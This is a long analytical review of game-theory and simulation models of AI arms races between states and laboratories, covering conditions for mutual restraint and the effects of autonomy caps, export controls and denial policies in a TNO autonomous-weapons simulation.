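A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. Winning is worth 60 more than losing, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 12. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is the chance of winning for a country that holds back while its rival accelerates, A is the value of winning and B is the value of losing. Accelerating also reduces the country's payoff by c.

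If c is 8, the gain from accelerating exceeds c and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates gets 74 instead of 70 against a cautious rival, and 62 instead of 50 against an accelerating one, so both accelerate and get 62. If c is 15, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets only 67, so neither has a reason to abandon shared caution. The game is then a coordination game, and an exit from the arms race exists.

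Shared racing is also an equilibrium, however great the danger. If one country accelerates, both bear c whatever the other does, so c does not affect the other's choice, and accelerating always leaves it better off by 12.

The payoffs also determine how much trust restraint requires. A country should be cautious if it puts the chance of its rival being cautious above 12/c, which is 80 per cent at c = 15 and 50 per cent at c = 24. At c = 15, two governments could agree that AGI is dangerous enough to make mutual restraint worthwhile, and still race because each was only 70 per cent sure that the other would hold back. Better communication, the third candidate exit, works by raising that confidence.

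### The same choice, made again and again

Countries can change speed over time, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI. If nobody does, the countries collect an interim return, such as income from less advanced AI. Each gets C if both are cautious and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

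Suppose first that each country must pick one speed and keep it. Shared caution is an equilibrium when:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With p = 0.9, there are nine interim rounds on average before AGI arrives. At c = 8, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 4 at the end, so restraint holds only if shared caution pays over about 0.44 (4/9) more per round than accelerating alone. That margin is small compared with the final prize of 100, but shared caution may not pay more at all. A country that accelerates alone will often have better products and weapons in the meantime, which makes F (its payoff per round) larger than C (the payoff per round from shared caution). The condition then fails at c = 8, however small the difference. At c = 15, restraint holds even if accelerating alone pays up to 0.33 more per round.

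Restraint is much easier if each country can react to the other. Under a rule known as a grim trigger, both are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Cheating does not pay when:

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If all the interim returns are equal, this simplifies to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With p = 0.9 the right-hand side is 1.2, so c = 8, which left both countries trapped in a race in the single game, is now more than enough. A country that cheats has better odds for only one round, in which AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, but it brings on the full danger of a race. Even an extra interim return of 7.5 in that round would not make cheating worthwhile.

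The one-round limit assumes that the other country notices cheating at once. If it takes n rounds to notice, the cheat's advantage grows to 12 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which stays below 8 for up to ten rounds. In the model, detection can therefore be slow as long as AGI is far off. Whether inspectors could detect a secret AI programme even within ten rounds is a practical question about verification.

The model also keeps p constant, as its authors acknowledge, although the chance of AGI arriving probably rises as research advances. At c = 8, with immediate detection, the trigger stops working once the chance of arrival in the coming round exceeds two-thirds, and rivals who foresaw that moment might start racing earlier. David Tan describes a similar problem in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Reliable monitoring calms a race while both sides are far from AGI, but near the end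 the slower side can see that it is about to lose and may rush out an unsafe system.

### What each term means for policy

| Term | Meaning | Policies that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | How much better it is to come first than second | Agreements to share benefits; credible promises that the winner will not dominate |
| x | The slower side's chance of still winning | Limits on what a sudden burst of effort can achieve, such as caps on computing power |
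| c | The danger both sides bear if either rushes | Joint assessments of the risk, which change what each side believes c to be |
| p | The chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | Few direct ones, though forecasts of arrival affect behaviour |
| C − F | The interim reward for shared caution over racing alone | Trade and technology access that a country loses if it races |
| C − D | The interim reward for shared caution over shared racing | Anything that lets both sides save money by not building |

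Halving the gap between first and second place, from 60 to 30, cuts the threshold from 12 to 6, as does raising x from 0.3 to 0.4. Either change would let the two countries that were trapped at c = 8 hold back. Scharre's view that a lead of six to twelve months matters little to an army implies that A − B is small. If he is right, military AI may be closer to a coordination game than talk of a race suggests.

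A cap on autonomy is harder to sustain. Suppose the cap requires a human to approve each action, and machine speed decides battles, so a side that keeps the cap alone has only a 10 per cent chance of prevailing. The threshold then doubles to 24. The shared danger is probably smaller too, because a malfunctioning weapon threatens the people near it more than both nations. The main exception is accidental escalation between automated forces, and any case for a mutual cap based on shared danger would depend heavily on that risk.

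Research that makes rapid development safer lowers c, which can eliminate an exit from the arms race. Two countries at c = 15 that trust each other get 70 each. If better safety methods cut c to 8, both are again tempted to accelerate, and they end up with 62 each. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress favours restraint. Firms that pace themselves advance as fast as safety does, so they give up less by pacing when safety research improves.

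### A moratorium in each side's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two states could each want to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the paper gives its formulas in full, so readers can check what the conclusion requires.

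Each state either pauses or races. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe inflicts harm C on both sides. W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. Racing against a state that pauses raises the racer's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take. At σ = 0.1, if two states are equal and only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time instead of 50.

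The formulas give two thresholds for C. When C is above the lower one, a state will pause if its rival does, and when C is above the higher one, the state will pause whatever its rival does.

| Situation | Both will pause if the other does, above C = | Both will pause regardless, above C = |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
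| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| One rival ahead, with a 73% chance of winning on equal terms | 2.79 | 13.4 |

The figures in the first row are not hard to meet. A government that thinks losing control of AI would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good already prefers a mutual pause to cheating on one. Between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in RAND's coordination game. Roussel and colleagues call this zone "Trust". Below it is "Preemption", where a race is the only equilibrium, and above it is "Safe Harmony", where neither side needs assurance about the other.

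RAND's model has no Safe Harmony because the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and it remains even if the cautious country wins. In the moratorium model, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a state that pauses can still make the world safer by winning. Applying that rule to the RAND example would raise the threshold for shared caution from 12 to about 17, but above c = 40 each country would be cautious whatever the other did. The results therefore depend heavily on whether a reckless project is dangerous only if it finishes first, a technical question that neither model addresses.

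The fourth zone, "Subversion", appears when one state has a large lead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little to lose. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time on equal terms and C is 2.5, it pauses even though this cuts its chance of winning to 62 per cent. This outcome is stable, but it is not an exit because one side is still racing. It is consistent with the finding in the title of an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

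A lead also makes a mutual pause harder. In the last row of the table, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 per cent by racing, so it will hold back only if C is above 2.79. This weakens the case for denying a rival its inputs as a way to achieve restraint. Export controls that widen a lead may make the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing.

The 15 per cent figure is the weakest input. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale, but those surveys do not imply any particular figure for a government in a race. If the figure is 5 per cent instead, C has to reach 2.93 before equal rivals will hold to a mutual pause.

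They also argue that governments are coming to see C as larger, citing open letters, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 over 1,300 computer scientists urged the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the prospects for diplomacy have improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May. But Tan points out that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025, as the warnings multiplied. Public alarm can differ from a government's private estimate of C, and the perceived advantage of winning may have been rising too.

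### When the shared danger does not deter

Tan goes further and argues that, once a race is under way, the size of the shared danger makes no difference. The first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I and gains V if the AGI is safe, which happens with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. If the second player gains nothing, each player prefers going first to letting the rival go first whenever V exceeds I/π. D drops out of the comparison because the expected loss from disaster is the same whoever goes first.

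If I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100, each player will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although the possible disaster makes deployment an expected loss until AGI is worth 37.5. Doubling D to 200 raises the break-even value to 62.5 but still leaves both players willing to deploy at 12.5, so a worse disaster only widens the range in which they knowingly deploy at an expected loss.

RAND's payoffs contain the same cancellation, in the column where the rival accelerates. The disagreement is about whether governments face a rival that will accelerate or one that might hold back. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate and compares deploying first with watching the rival deploy, which leaves out the case in which both wait. That assumption fits the last weeks of a race better than its early years, which suggests that restraint is best secured before either side is close to finishing.

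Tan proposes changing the prize or the penalty. In the example with D = 100, guaranteeing the runner-up 40 per cent of the value would delay deployment until AGI was worth 62.5, which is also the point a planner who cared about both players would choose. Alternatively, whoever deploys an uncertified system could forfeit a deposit. For the same delay, the deposit would have to be twice D. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, though smaller deposits would help with smaller disasters. A deposit makes part of a shared risk private. Han's first model assumed private risk, with the danger falling on the careless participant, and such a risk can deter someone even when their rival is already racing.

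In Philip Root's June 2026 paper for RAND, the United States and China would enjoy the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the game is played only once. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and sudden "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and each intensifies the competition. Conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation could appear only when the model also includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of the technology.

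In both RAND papers, a large enough shared danger can create an exit, but repetition helps restraint in the earlier paper and hurts it in Root's. Repetition helps when a country expects its rival to be cautious in return, and it can do harm when the gains from one round become weapons for the next.

Some analysts think the threat of sabotage promotes stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect rivals to disable its projects, much as nuclear retaliation deters a first strike. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat is not credible. Even if it were, such deterrence would restrain a race by keeping both sides ready to attack, and the security dilemma would continue as each side prepared.

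### Where the shared premises give way

RAND's model gives both countries the same payoffs. If one country values victory more, so that its gap between first and second place is 100 instead of 60, its threshold rises to 20 while the other's stays at 12. At c = 15, the country with the higher threshold will accelerate whatever the other does, and the other will then accelerate too. The exit therefore depends on the higher threshold, and averaging the two would be misleading.

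Disagreement about the danger works the same way. If one government puts c at 15 and the other at 8, both will race. Mistrust of the other side's competence is worse. Suppose a player in Tan's example thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent. Going first now seems to reduce the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. With D at 100, that reduction is worth 20, twice the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a system with no value to forestall the rival. Here a greater fear of disaster makes racing more attractive, so telling governments that AI is dangerous will help only if they do not also conclude that the other side's AI is more dangerous than their own.

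States also contain companies with their own incentives. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow, whereas Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the companies themselves. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses experts in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the laboratories race and calculates a chance of about 4 per cent under the rule. If one laboratory slows alone, the others slow only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. On 29 September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed and does not slow the race in Gan's model. A government that agreed to restraint with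 a foreign rival would first need a rule that bound its own companies.

Assuming exactly one winner may exaggerate the trap. If second place were worth 80 instead of 40, the RAND threshold would fall from 12 to 4, and a late starter that could easily copy the leader might even do better by waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is against a state's own interest, because its benefits may be smaller than they look and it makes rivals more likely to race. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on AI strategy, values cooperation at 95 for each side and victory at 100, on the view that advanced AI could make everyone rich. Any shared danger worth more than 5 would then remove the temptation to race. The essay attributes racing to governments' belief that mutual security is technically impossible. If so, changing the payoffs would not solve the problem, because governments would still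 not see mutual security as an option.

### Could a faster race be safer?

In every model so far, speed is the source of danger, but Sarah Kreps disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI, during a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten that period, and AGI might then reduce misunderstanding by helping leaders forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

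The RAND model can represent part of this. If each round without AGI carries a 1 per cent chance of war by miscalculation, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the chance of war before AGI arrives is about 8 per cent. Doubling the speed of arrival cuts that to about 4 per cent. Acceleration would then be worthwhile if it added less than 4 percentage points of equally serious danger from accidents and loss of control. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expects it to add far more. Brundage writes that competition has already cut the time for outside safety testing to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months.

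Kreps and Brundage also assume very different timelines. Kreps places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity that moving faster could shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If the wait is that short, moving faster would remove little ambiguity.

Kreps's proposal also requires governments to see enough of each other's test results and computing use to follow each other's progress. Kreps concedes that this creates a prisoner's dilemma of its own. A state that reveals its progress may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to hide. A fast race between secretive states would combine the dangers that both authors fear.

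## Simulating a race for autonomous weapons under thousands of assumptions

Game theory can identify choices that two rivals would stick to, but the games described so far leave out factories, budgets and delivery times. System dynamics simulations include them. The analyst describes what makes quantities such as drones, money and trained staff build up and run down, and a computer calculates how they change over the years. Since nobody knows the right numbers for a race in military AI, researchers can run the simulation thousands of times with different numbers and look for patterns in the results.

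In 2023, Wilmes built a simulation at TNO in which two fictional nations compete to build autonomous weapons, and ran it under thousands of assumptions. Wilmes and van Waas published a shorter account for NATO's research organisation in 2024. Capping autonomy made arms races less common, and cutting off one nation's money and technology came much closer to ending them. The second result is weaker than it looks because of how the model defines a race and what it leaves out.

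### How the model works

A system dynamics model consists of stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops. A stock is anything that accumulates, such as drones in service. Flows, such as deliveries and retirements, raise or lower a stock. Delays separate a decision from its effect. A feedback loop forms when a change in a stock leads to a further change in the same stock. For example, A's new drones lead B to buy more, and B's purchases lead A to buy more still.

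The starting point was Forrester's 1984 simulation of the nuclear race, in which each superpower sought a margin of superiority over the other. D. P. Kreutzer described a version of it in 1985. Willem Auping, who supervised the TNO thesis at Delft University of Technology, had already rebuilt Kreutzer's version. Wilmes added autonomy, technology and personnel to Auping's model.

Nation A is the leading power. It is richer, better armed and further ahead in technology, and it insists on more human control. Nation B is the rising power, with a smaller economy that grows faster. These are some of the ranges from which the simulation draws its numbers:

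| Quantity | Nation A | Nation B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| Yearly GDP growth | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Working life of a system | 20–30 years | 5–25 years |
| Basic number of operators per system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Time to change the desired margin of superiority | 0.7–2 years | 0.7–2 years |

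At the midpoints of these ranges, A's economy starts about eight times as large as B's. China's economy is well over half the size of America's, so in most runs the rising nation is a much weaker challenger than China.

One of the model's three linked parts represents the race. In it, each nation estimates how many autonomous systems the other has, multiplies that number by the margin of superiority it wants, and orders enough to close the gap. Its estimate can be wrong by up to 25 per cent in either direction. Suppose nation A has 3,000 systems, and nation B has 800 and wants to match it. With accurate intelligence B orders 2,200 systems, but if it overestimates A's fleet by 25 per cent it orders 2,950. Authorising the order takes up to two years and procurement takes another two to ten, so B may still be receiving the systems long after A's fleet has changed.

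Another part tracks the quality of each fleet, meaning its average technical sophistication and level of autonomy. Civilian research improves the available AI along an S-shaped curve, whatever the two armed forces do. Fleets improve more slowly because old systems stay in service for years. This favours B, which has fewer old systems lowering its average.

The rest of the model covers money and staff. When a nation's budget for autonomous systems is too small for the fleet it wants, it spends a larger share of GDP on defence. Operators and maintenance crews also cost money, and less autonomous systems need more operators. A's higher ethical standards appear only as extra operators and longer training, which make its fleet more expensive but do not prevent accidents or mistaken attacks in the model. Wilmes's suggestion that A might sometimes do well to relax its standards follows largely from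 including the costs of human control but none of its benefits.

### Searching thousands of runs for arms races

The model has 66 uncertain quantities. Even if each could take only a low or a high value, there would be more than 70 billion billion combinations. Scenario discovery instead runs a well-spread sample of them, marks the runs that produce a chosen outcome, and searches for the assumptions those runs share.

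Wilmes set a range for each quantity, using data on real defence budgets for some and estimates for many others. He then used Latin hypercube sampling to choose the values for 5,000 runs. This method divides each range into 5,000 equal slices, takes one value from every slice, and shuffles the values so that they combine at random. It covers every part of each range, whereas a purely random draw might include few very fast reactions, for instance.

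Each run simulates 30 years in steps of about a day and a half. A run counts as an arms race if either nation meets the 50 per cent spending test described earlier. The thesis measures spending as a share of GDP, which makes the test much harder for a fast-growing nation to meet. If B's economy grows by 10 per cent a year, B can raise its defence budget by 61 per cent in five years without changing its share of GDP.

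The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm, then searches for conditions that separate races from other runs. It starts with a "box" that contains every run and repeatedly removes a thin slice of one quantity's range, such as the slowest reaction times. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal most raises the proportion of races among the remaining runs. The analyst judges the resulting box by its density, the share of runs inside it that are races, and its coverage, the share of all races that fall inside it. If 2,000 of 5,000 runs are races, a box with 500 races and 100 other runs has a density of 83 per cent but a coverage of 25 per cent.

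To compare policies, Wilmes ran the model 1,000 times for each one and used robust decision making, a method for choosing policies that have low regret in most possible futures. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. If a cap leaves defence spending at 5 per cent of GDP in a future where denial would have held it to 3, the cap's regret is 2 percentage points. Wilmes names regret as the measure but ranks the policies by how many runs become races and how often A wins. A policy that usually does well but occasionally does terribly could still rank highly on averages like these.

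Every value within a range had the same weight, however plausible it was, so a finding that 40 per cent of runs were arms races does not mean that a real race has a 40 per cent chance. The percentage also depends on the ranges chosen. In a separate test that halved the bottom of each range and doubled the top, 75 per cent of runs became races.

### What set off the races

With no policy in place, about 40 per cent of the runs became arms races. Both nations met the spending test in 79 per cent of those races, A alone in about 9 per cent and B alone in about 13 per cent.

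A typical race begins with B far behind and buying heavily to catch up. B's new systems are more modern than much of A's older fleet, so the gap in quality narrows. Once B nears or overtakes A in quality, A expands its own fleet. Spending tends to level off if A keeps a narrow lead, but it can climb on both sides until the run ends if A loses that lead. When B builds large numbers of low-quality systems, A often stays out of the race.

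Quick reactions were the clearest driver of races. PRIM's best description of a race had four conditions: A adjusts its desired superiority quickly, B does so too, B starts with small armed forces, and B somewhat overestimates A's autonomous fleet. But these conditions covered only about 25 per cent of the races. Tightening them until 85 per cent of the runs that met them were races reduced the coverage to below 20 per cent. For one-sided races, PRIM did little better than guessing.

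Wilmes therefore compared the average value of each quantity in runs with and without races. Reaction times were again shorter in the races. B also tended to start with a smaller force and develop AI faster, while A spent more on autonomous systems from the start. The sampling sets each quantity independently, so this comparison works rather like a randomised experiment and is good evidence that quick reactions cause races inside the model. It cannot show which combinations of conditions matter, and the low coverage of the PRIM box suggests that races can start in several ways.

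Economic growth is a less reliable clue. Wilmes and van Waas write in their abstract that most runs lead to races unless the leading nation keeps a strong economy and the rising nation cannot build advanced systems. Yet they report races in only 40 per cent of runs. In the thesis, nation A's economy also grew faster than average in the runs that became races.

The finding about reactions offers some support for mediation, and B's tendency to overestimate A offers a little for better communication and transparency, but the simulation tested neither policy. The model has no mediator, and no run has two nations that react quickly at first and then slow down partway through.

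### What each policy achieved

The simulation tested a mutual cap at level five of the autonomy scale, applied from the first year, from year 15, or as soon as either nation reached that level. It also tested two kinds of denial by A. Denying quality inputs cuts B off from skilled researchers and from components such as semiconductors and sensors whenever B's systems become as effective as A's. Denying funding stops B from acquiring new systems whenever B has as many as A.

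The nation with the stronger autonomous fleet in year 30 wins. Fleet strength is the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness. The last column below combines the thesis's figures for runs with and without a race.

| Policy | Runs that became races | Races A wins | Other runs A wins | All runs A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
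| Cap at year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap once level five is reached | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| A denies B quality inputs | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| A denies B funding | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
| A denies B both | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Each denies the other both | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

With 1,000 runs per policy, chance alone could easily explain a gap of two percentage points, such as the one between the later caps. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance.

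The figures in the table do not support Wilmes's conclusion that caps are bad for A because they increase the number of races it loses. Without a policy, A loses 76 per cent of the races, or about 30 per cent of all runs. With a cap from the start, it loses 90 per cent of the races, but races are rarer, so this is only 22 per cent of all runs. A's overall chance of finishing ahead stays at about 40 per cent. On these numbers, a leading nation would have little reason to oppose an early cap if it mainly wanted to win, and good reason to support one if it also wanted to avoid a race.

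The thesis also contradicts itself on whether caps reduce races. According to one passage, the cap applied from the start cuts races by 40 per cent, which matches the fall from 40 to 24 per cent of runs. But according to a later passage, which offers an explanation, this cap produces slightly more races than no policy, and so does the cap at level five. The figures are probably more reliable than that explanation, since Wilmes and van Waas also report a fall, to 29 per cent, the average of the three caps. Even so, they argue that restricting autonomy may be counterproductive because competition in numbers makes arms races worse.

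There are smaller discrepancies too. According to the text of the thesis, denying quality inputs reduces the number of races by 30 per cent, but a fall from 40 to 35 per cent of runs is a reduction of only about 12 per cent. In the 2024 version, A wins 26 per cent of races without a policy, instead of 24. The higher figure matches an unweighted average of A's results in two-sided, A-only and B-only races, even though two-sided races are more common.

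### Why a cap moves the race from quality to numbers

A nation in the model needs fewer systems if it has better ones. If B has 1,000 systems and A's are twice as effective, A needs only 500 to match B's combined effectiveness. A cap that brings both fleets to the same level of autonomy removes much of that advantage, and A may then need close to 1,000. A also needs more operators for each system, so B can usually expand more cheaply. This is why A wins only 10 to 15 per cent of the races that occur under a cap.

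A cap also forces both nations to hire more people, because less autonomous systems need more operators. Some of the extra spending under a cap therefore goes to recruitment and training. Each nation treats the size of the other's military workforce as part of the threat, so hiring operators for a capped fleet can provoke the rival to expand too.

Caps still reduce the number of races overall. One likely reason, which Wilmes mentions, is that a fleet with less autonomy looks less dangerous. Another is that B overtaking A in autonomy sets off some of the steepest rises in spending, and a cap limits how far ahead B can get. Judging by the figures, these two effects outweigh the shift towards numbers, although the thesis emphasises the shift more.

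Later caps are less effective, partly because the cap restricts the AI that a nation may develop, while systems with more autonomy can remain in service for years. In one run the cap took effect in year 24, when the available AI could already support level seven. The nations could keep competing on quality until their fleets had slowly returned to level five.

The results also depend on the model's assumption that every step on the ten-level autonomy scale adds the same effectiveness. Wilmes considers this doubtful, since moving from level one to level two gives a human a full set of options, while moving from nine to ten mostly means that the computer stops informing anyone. If the top levels add little, both nations give up less effectiveness under a cap at five than the model assumes, and they have less reason to compensate with numbers. But if speed decides battles, the largest gain may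 come just above level five, where the computer no longer waits for approval, and nations would give up more by keeping the cap than the model assumes.

Neither version of the study tests a treaty that limits both autonomy and numbers. Wilmes doubts that one would work, because armed forces can adapt civilian drones quickly. The study also could not test limiting the weapons to defensive uses, because its model does not separate defensive systems from offensive ones. Wilmes and van Waas suggest investigating whether cooperation could achieve the same results as denial with fewer side effects.

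### Does denial really work best?

Denying B both funding and quality inputs reduces races from 40 to 10 per cent of runs, but nearly all of the reduction comes from denying funding. Denying quality inputs alone leaves races at 35 per cent, which is higher than under any of the three caps. In this model, restraint therefore prevents more races than denial when both target quality. Denying both funding and quality inputs does better than the caps only because it also limits numbers, which none of the caps do.

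Export controls on chips deny a rival quality inputs, so the model gives little support to the form of denial that governments use. Cutting a rival's defence budget from outside is much harder. Wilmes suggests a fake news campaign to convince B's public that its army was building "killer robots" and so force B's government to cut the funding. Wilmes and van Waas concede that censorship could defeat such a campaign. It also seems unlikely that one would persuade China's leaders to shrink their army's budget.

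Funding denial also succeeds partly because of how the model defines a race. The model detects a race by a steep rise in defence spending, and this policy directly blocks B's purchases. When both nations deny each other funds, races disappear, which Wilmes describes as "to be expected". That result shows that the policy works as coded, but it is very little evidence about whether real governments would stop competing.

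Denial in the model always succeeds, costs nothing and leaves the rival's grievances unchanged, because the numbers that represent them stay fixed for all 30 years. Even killing B's leading scientists would not increase its grievances. The thesis mentions such killings as the most brutal way to deny skilled staff, citing Israel's campaign against Iranian nuclear scientists. The model has no war, so B cannot retaliate by force. It also has no third countries to supply the missing chips and no diplomats to negotiate an end to the restrictions. In the earlier Richardson example, export controls achieved nothing once they had doubled the rival's grievance, but the TNO model leaves out any such increase. Wilmes accepts that a nation caught interfering in this way would probably make tensions worse.

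Evidence from the chip dispute between the United States and China also casts doubt on these assumptions. *China's semiconductor conundrum* (Shrivastava and Jash, 2025) identifies four ways in which Chinese chipmakers have got round American sanctions, and argues that the sanctions sped up China's own innovation. In the model, restrictions never cause B to do more research of its own. The Cold War evidence is ambiguous. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, cites a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind America's, judged export controls only "possibly" a factor, and placed more of the blame on Soviet production and management.

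China has also retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and complaining to the World Trade Organization, according to *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026), which concludes that the long-term effectiveness of American controls is questionable. Since April 2025 China has required export licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets, a requirement that Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* links to the American controls on advanced computing. The two countries' restrictions are a real but partial case of mutual denial, which ends every race in the simulation. Yet a year later the American administration was seeking the large increase in defence spending described earlier.

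The results for denial depend heavily on the assumption that it always works, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose instead that attempts to deny both inputs sometimes fail, and that a failed attempt has no effect. Races occur in 10 per cent of runs when denial works and 40 per cent when it fails, so if it works half the time, they occur in about 25 per cent. An early cap does slightly better, at 24 per cent. If a failed attempt also angers the rival enough to raise the share of races to 50 per cent, denial has to succeed about 65 per cent of the time to match the cap. The cap should be tested in the same way, because the nations in the model never cheat on it.

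Some races still occur even when denial succeeds. They are most common when B develops technology quickly, needs few staff and faces a strong, fast-reacting A. A leading nation would be most tempted to try denial against this kind of rival. In 46 per cent of the remaining races, only B meets the spending test. Some of these occur because B, without advanced AI, has to recruit and train many more operators, and its payroll alone can push spending up.

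Where denial ends the competition, it mostly does so by defeating B. A finishes ahead in 85 per cent of runs when it denies B both inputs, and in 97 per cent when each nation denies the other. B's best chance of overtaking A is to race, so it would have good reason to resume racing if the restrictions lapsed after year 30.

### Spending that no economy could bear

In about 29 per cent of the original 5,000 runs, at least one nation spends more than 46 per cent of its GDP on defence, a level the thesis treats as extreme. That is about fourteen times the share the United States now spends. All of these runs count as arms races, and they make up roughly two-thirds of all the races. Only about one in six of the other runs is a race.

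These runs are possible because spending never damages the economy. GDP grows at a fixed rate even when half of it goes to the armed forces. Unlike in Richardson's equations, no fatigue slows the build-up, and a nation that feels insecure spends a larger share of its GDP on the military. In some of these runs, B overtakes A in autonomy but keeps spending to match A, which it sees is still richer and has a larger workforce.

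Wilmes defends the model by arguing that it is meant to find the conditions that lead to races, not to predict what a race would cost. On this view, a run with an absurd budget still shows which circumstances push two nations to escalate. Wilmes also dismisses some of the combinations of numbers behind such runs as unrealistic.

This defence is reasonable for the model's general account of escalation but weaker for the detailed findings. Two-thirds of the races are extreme, so the average conditions for "a race" mostly describe runs that would be impossible in practice. The policy results have the same weakness, because the thesis does not report how each policy performs without the extreme runs. Denying funding might mainly prevent budgets that no nation could have sustained anyway. Repeating the analysis with a limit on spending, or with growth that slows as defence takes a larger share,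 would help settle this.

### A simulation in which the rivals learn

A 2025 simulation of American and Chinese technology policy includes the reaction to denial that the TNO model lacks. It concerns competition over technology in general, so it does not track weapons or military budgets. One of its appendices, *Mathematical Formulation of the Simulation*, sets out three linked equations. One gives the rate at which X, the intensity of American export controls, changes:

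dX/dt = a(Z) − b(Y)

Z shows how far the world's technology system has moved towards splitting in two, and the United States adjusts its controls in response through a(Z). Y is Chinese investment in technology, which weakens the controls through b(Y). Z itself changes at a rate e(X, Y), which depends on what both countries do. The remaining equation describes Chinese investment:

dY/dt = c(X) − dY²

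The term c(X) raises China's investment as controls tighten, while dY² makes each further increase more expensive. If the controls stay constant, investment stops growing at √(c/d), so quadrupling China's response only doubles that level.

The simulation combines these equations with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. It keeps a score, Q, for every pairing of situation and action, and updates the score after each attempt:

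new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate α controls how much the latest result changes the score, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. Another appendix, *Q-learning Simulation Model Assumptions*, sets α at 0.8, γ at 0.9 and the number of iterations at 1,000. If an action with a score of zero earns a reward of 10 and leads to a situation whose best score is 20, its new score is 0.8 × (10 + 0.9 × 20), or 22.4. These players discover the payoffs as they go, rather than knowing them from the start as in the game theory models.

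In the results, Chinese investment rises quickly and then slows as its cost grows. American controls rise and fall in response, and the technology system gradually moves towards a split. Denial produces neither a clear winner nor an exit. This outcome fits the chip dispute better than TNO's mutual denial does.

However, the outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. The analyst fixed the rewards in advance, with "Increase" earning more when the technology gap is low or medium and "Maintain" earning more when it is high. Players who learn from those rewards will tend to escalate until the gap is high. The move towards a split is also largely assumed, because the appendix describes e(X, Y) as pushing the system in that direction. If that term is always positive, the simulation can only show how fast the split happens. The appendices also list only one value for each setting, so they don't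 show how the results would change under other assumptions, whereas showing this was the main strength of the TNO study.

Woods (2023) reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model. *When the chips are down* uses a related method, Coordinating Q-Learning, to simulate how the United States and China signal their intentions over semiconductors. Woods chose this method to avoid the strong assumptions about rationality that make many signalling models hard to test. The results suggest that the rivalry risks fracturing the world's technology systems and weakening existing international rules.

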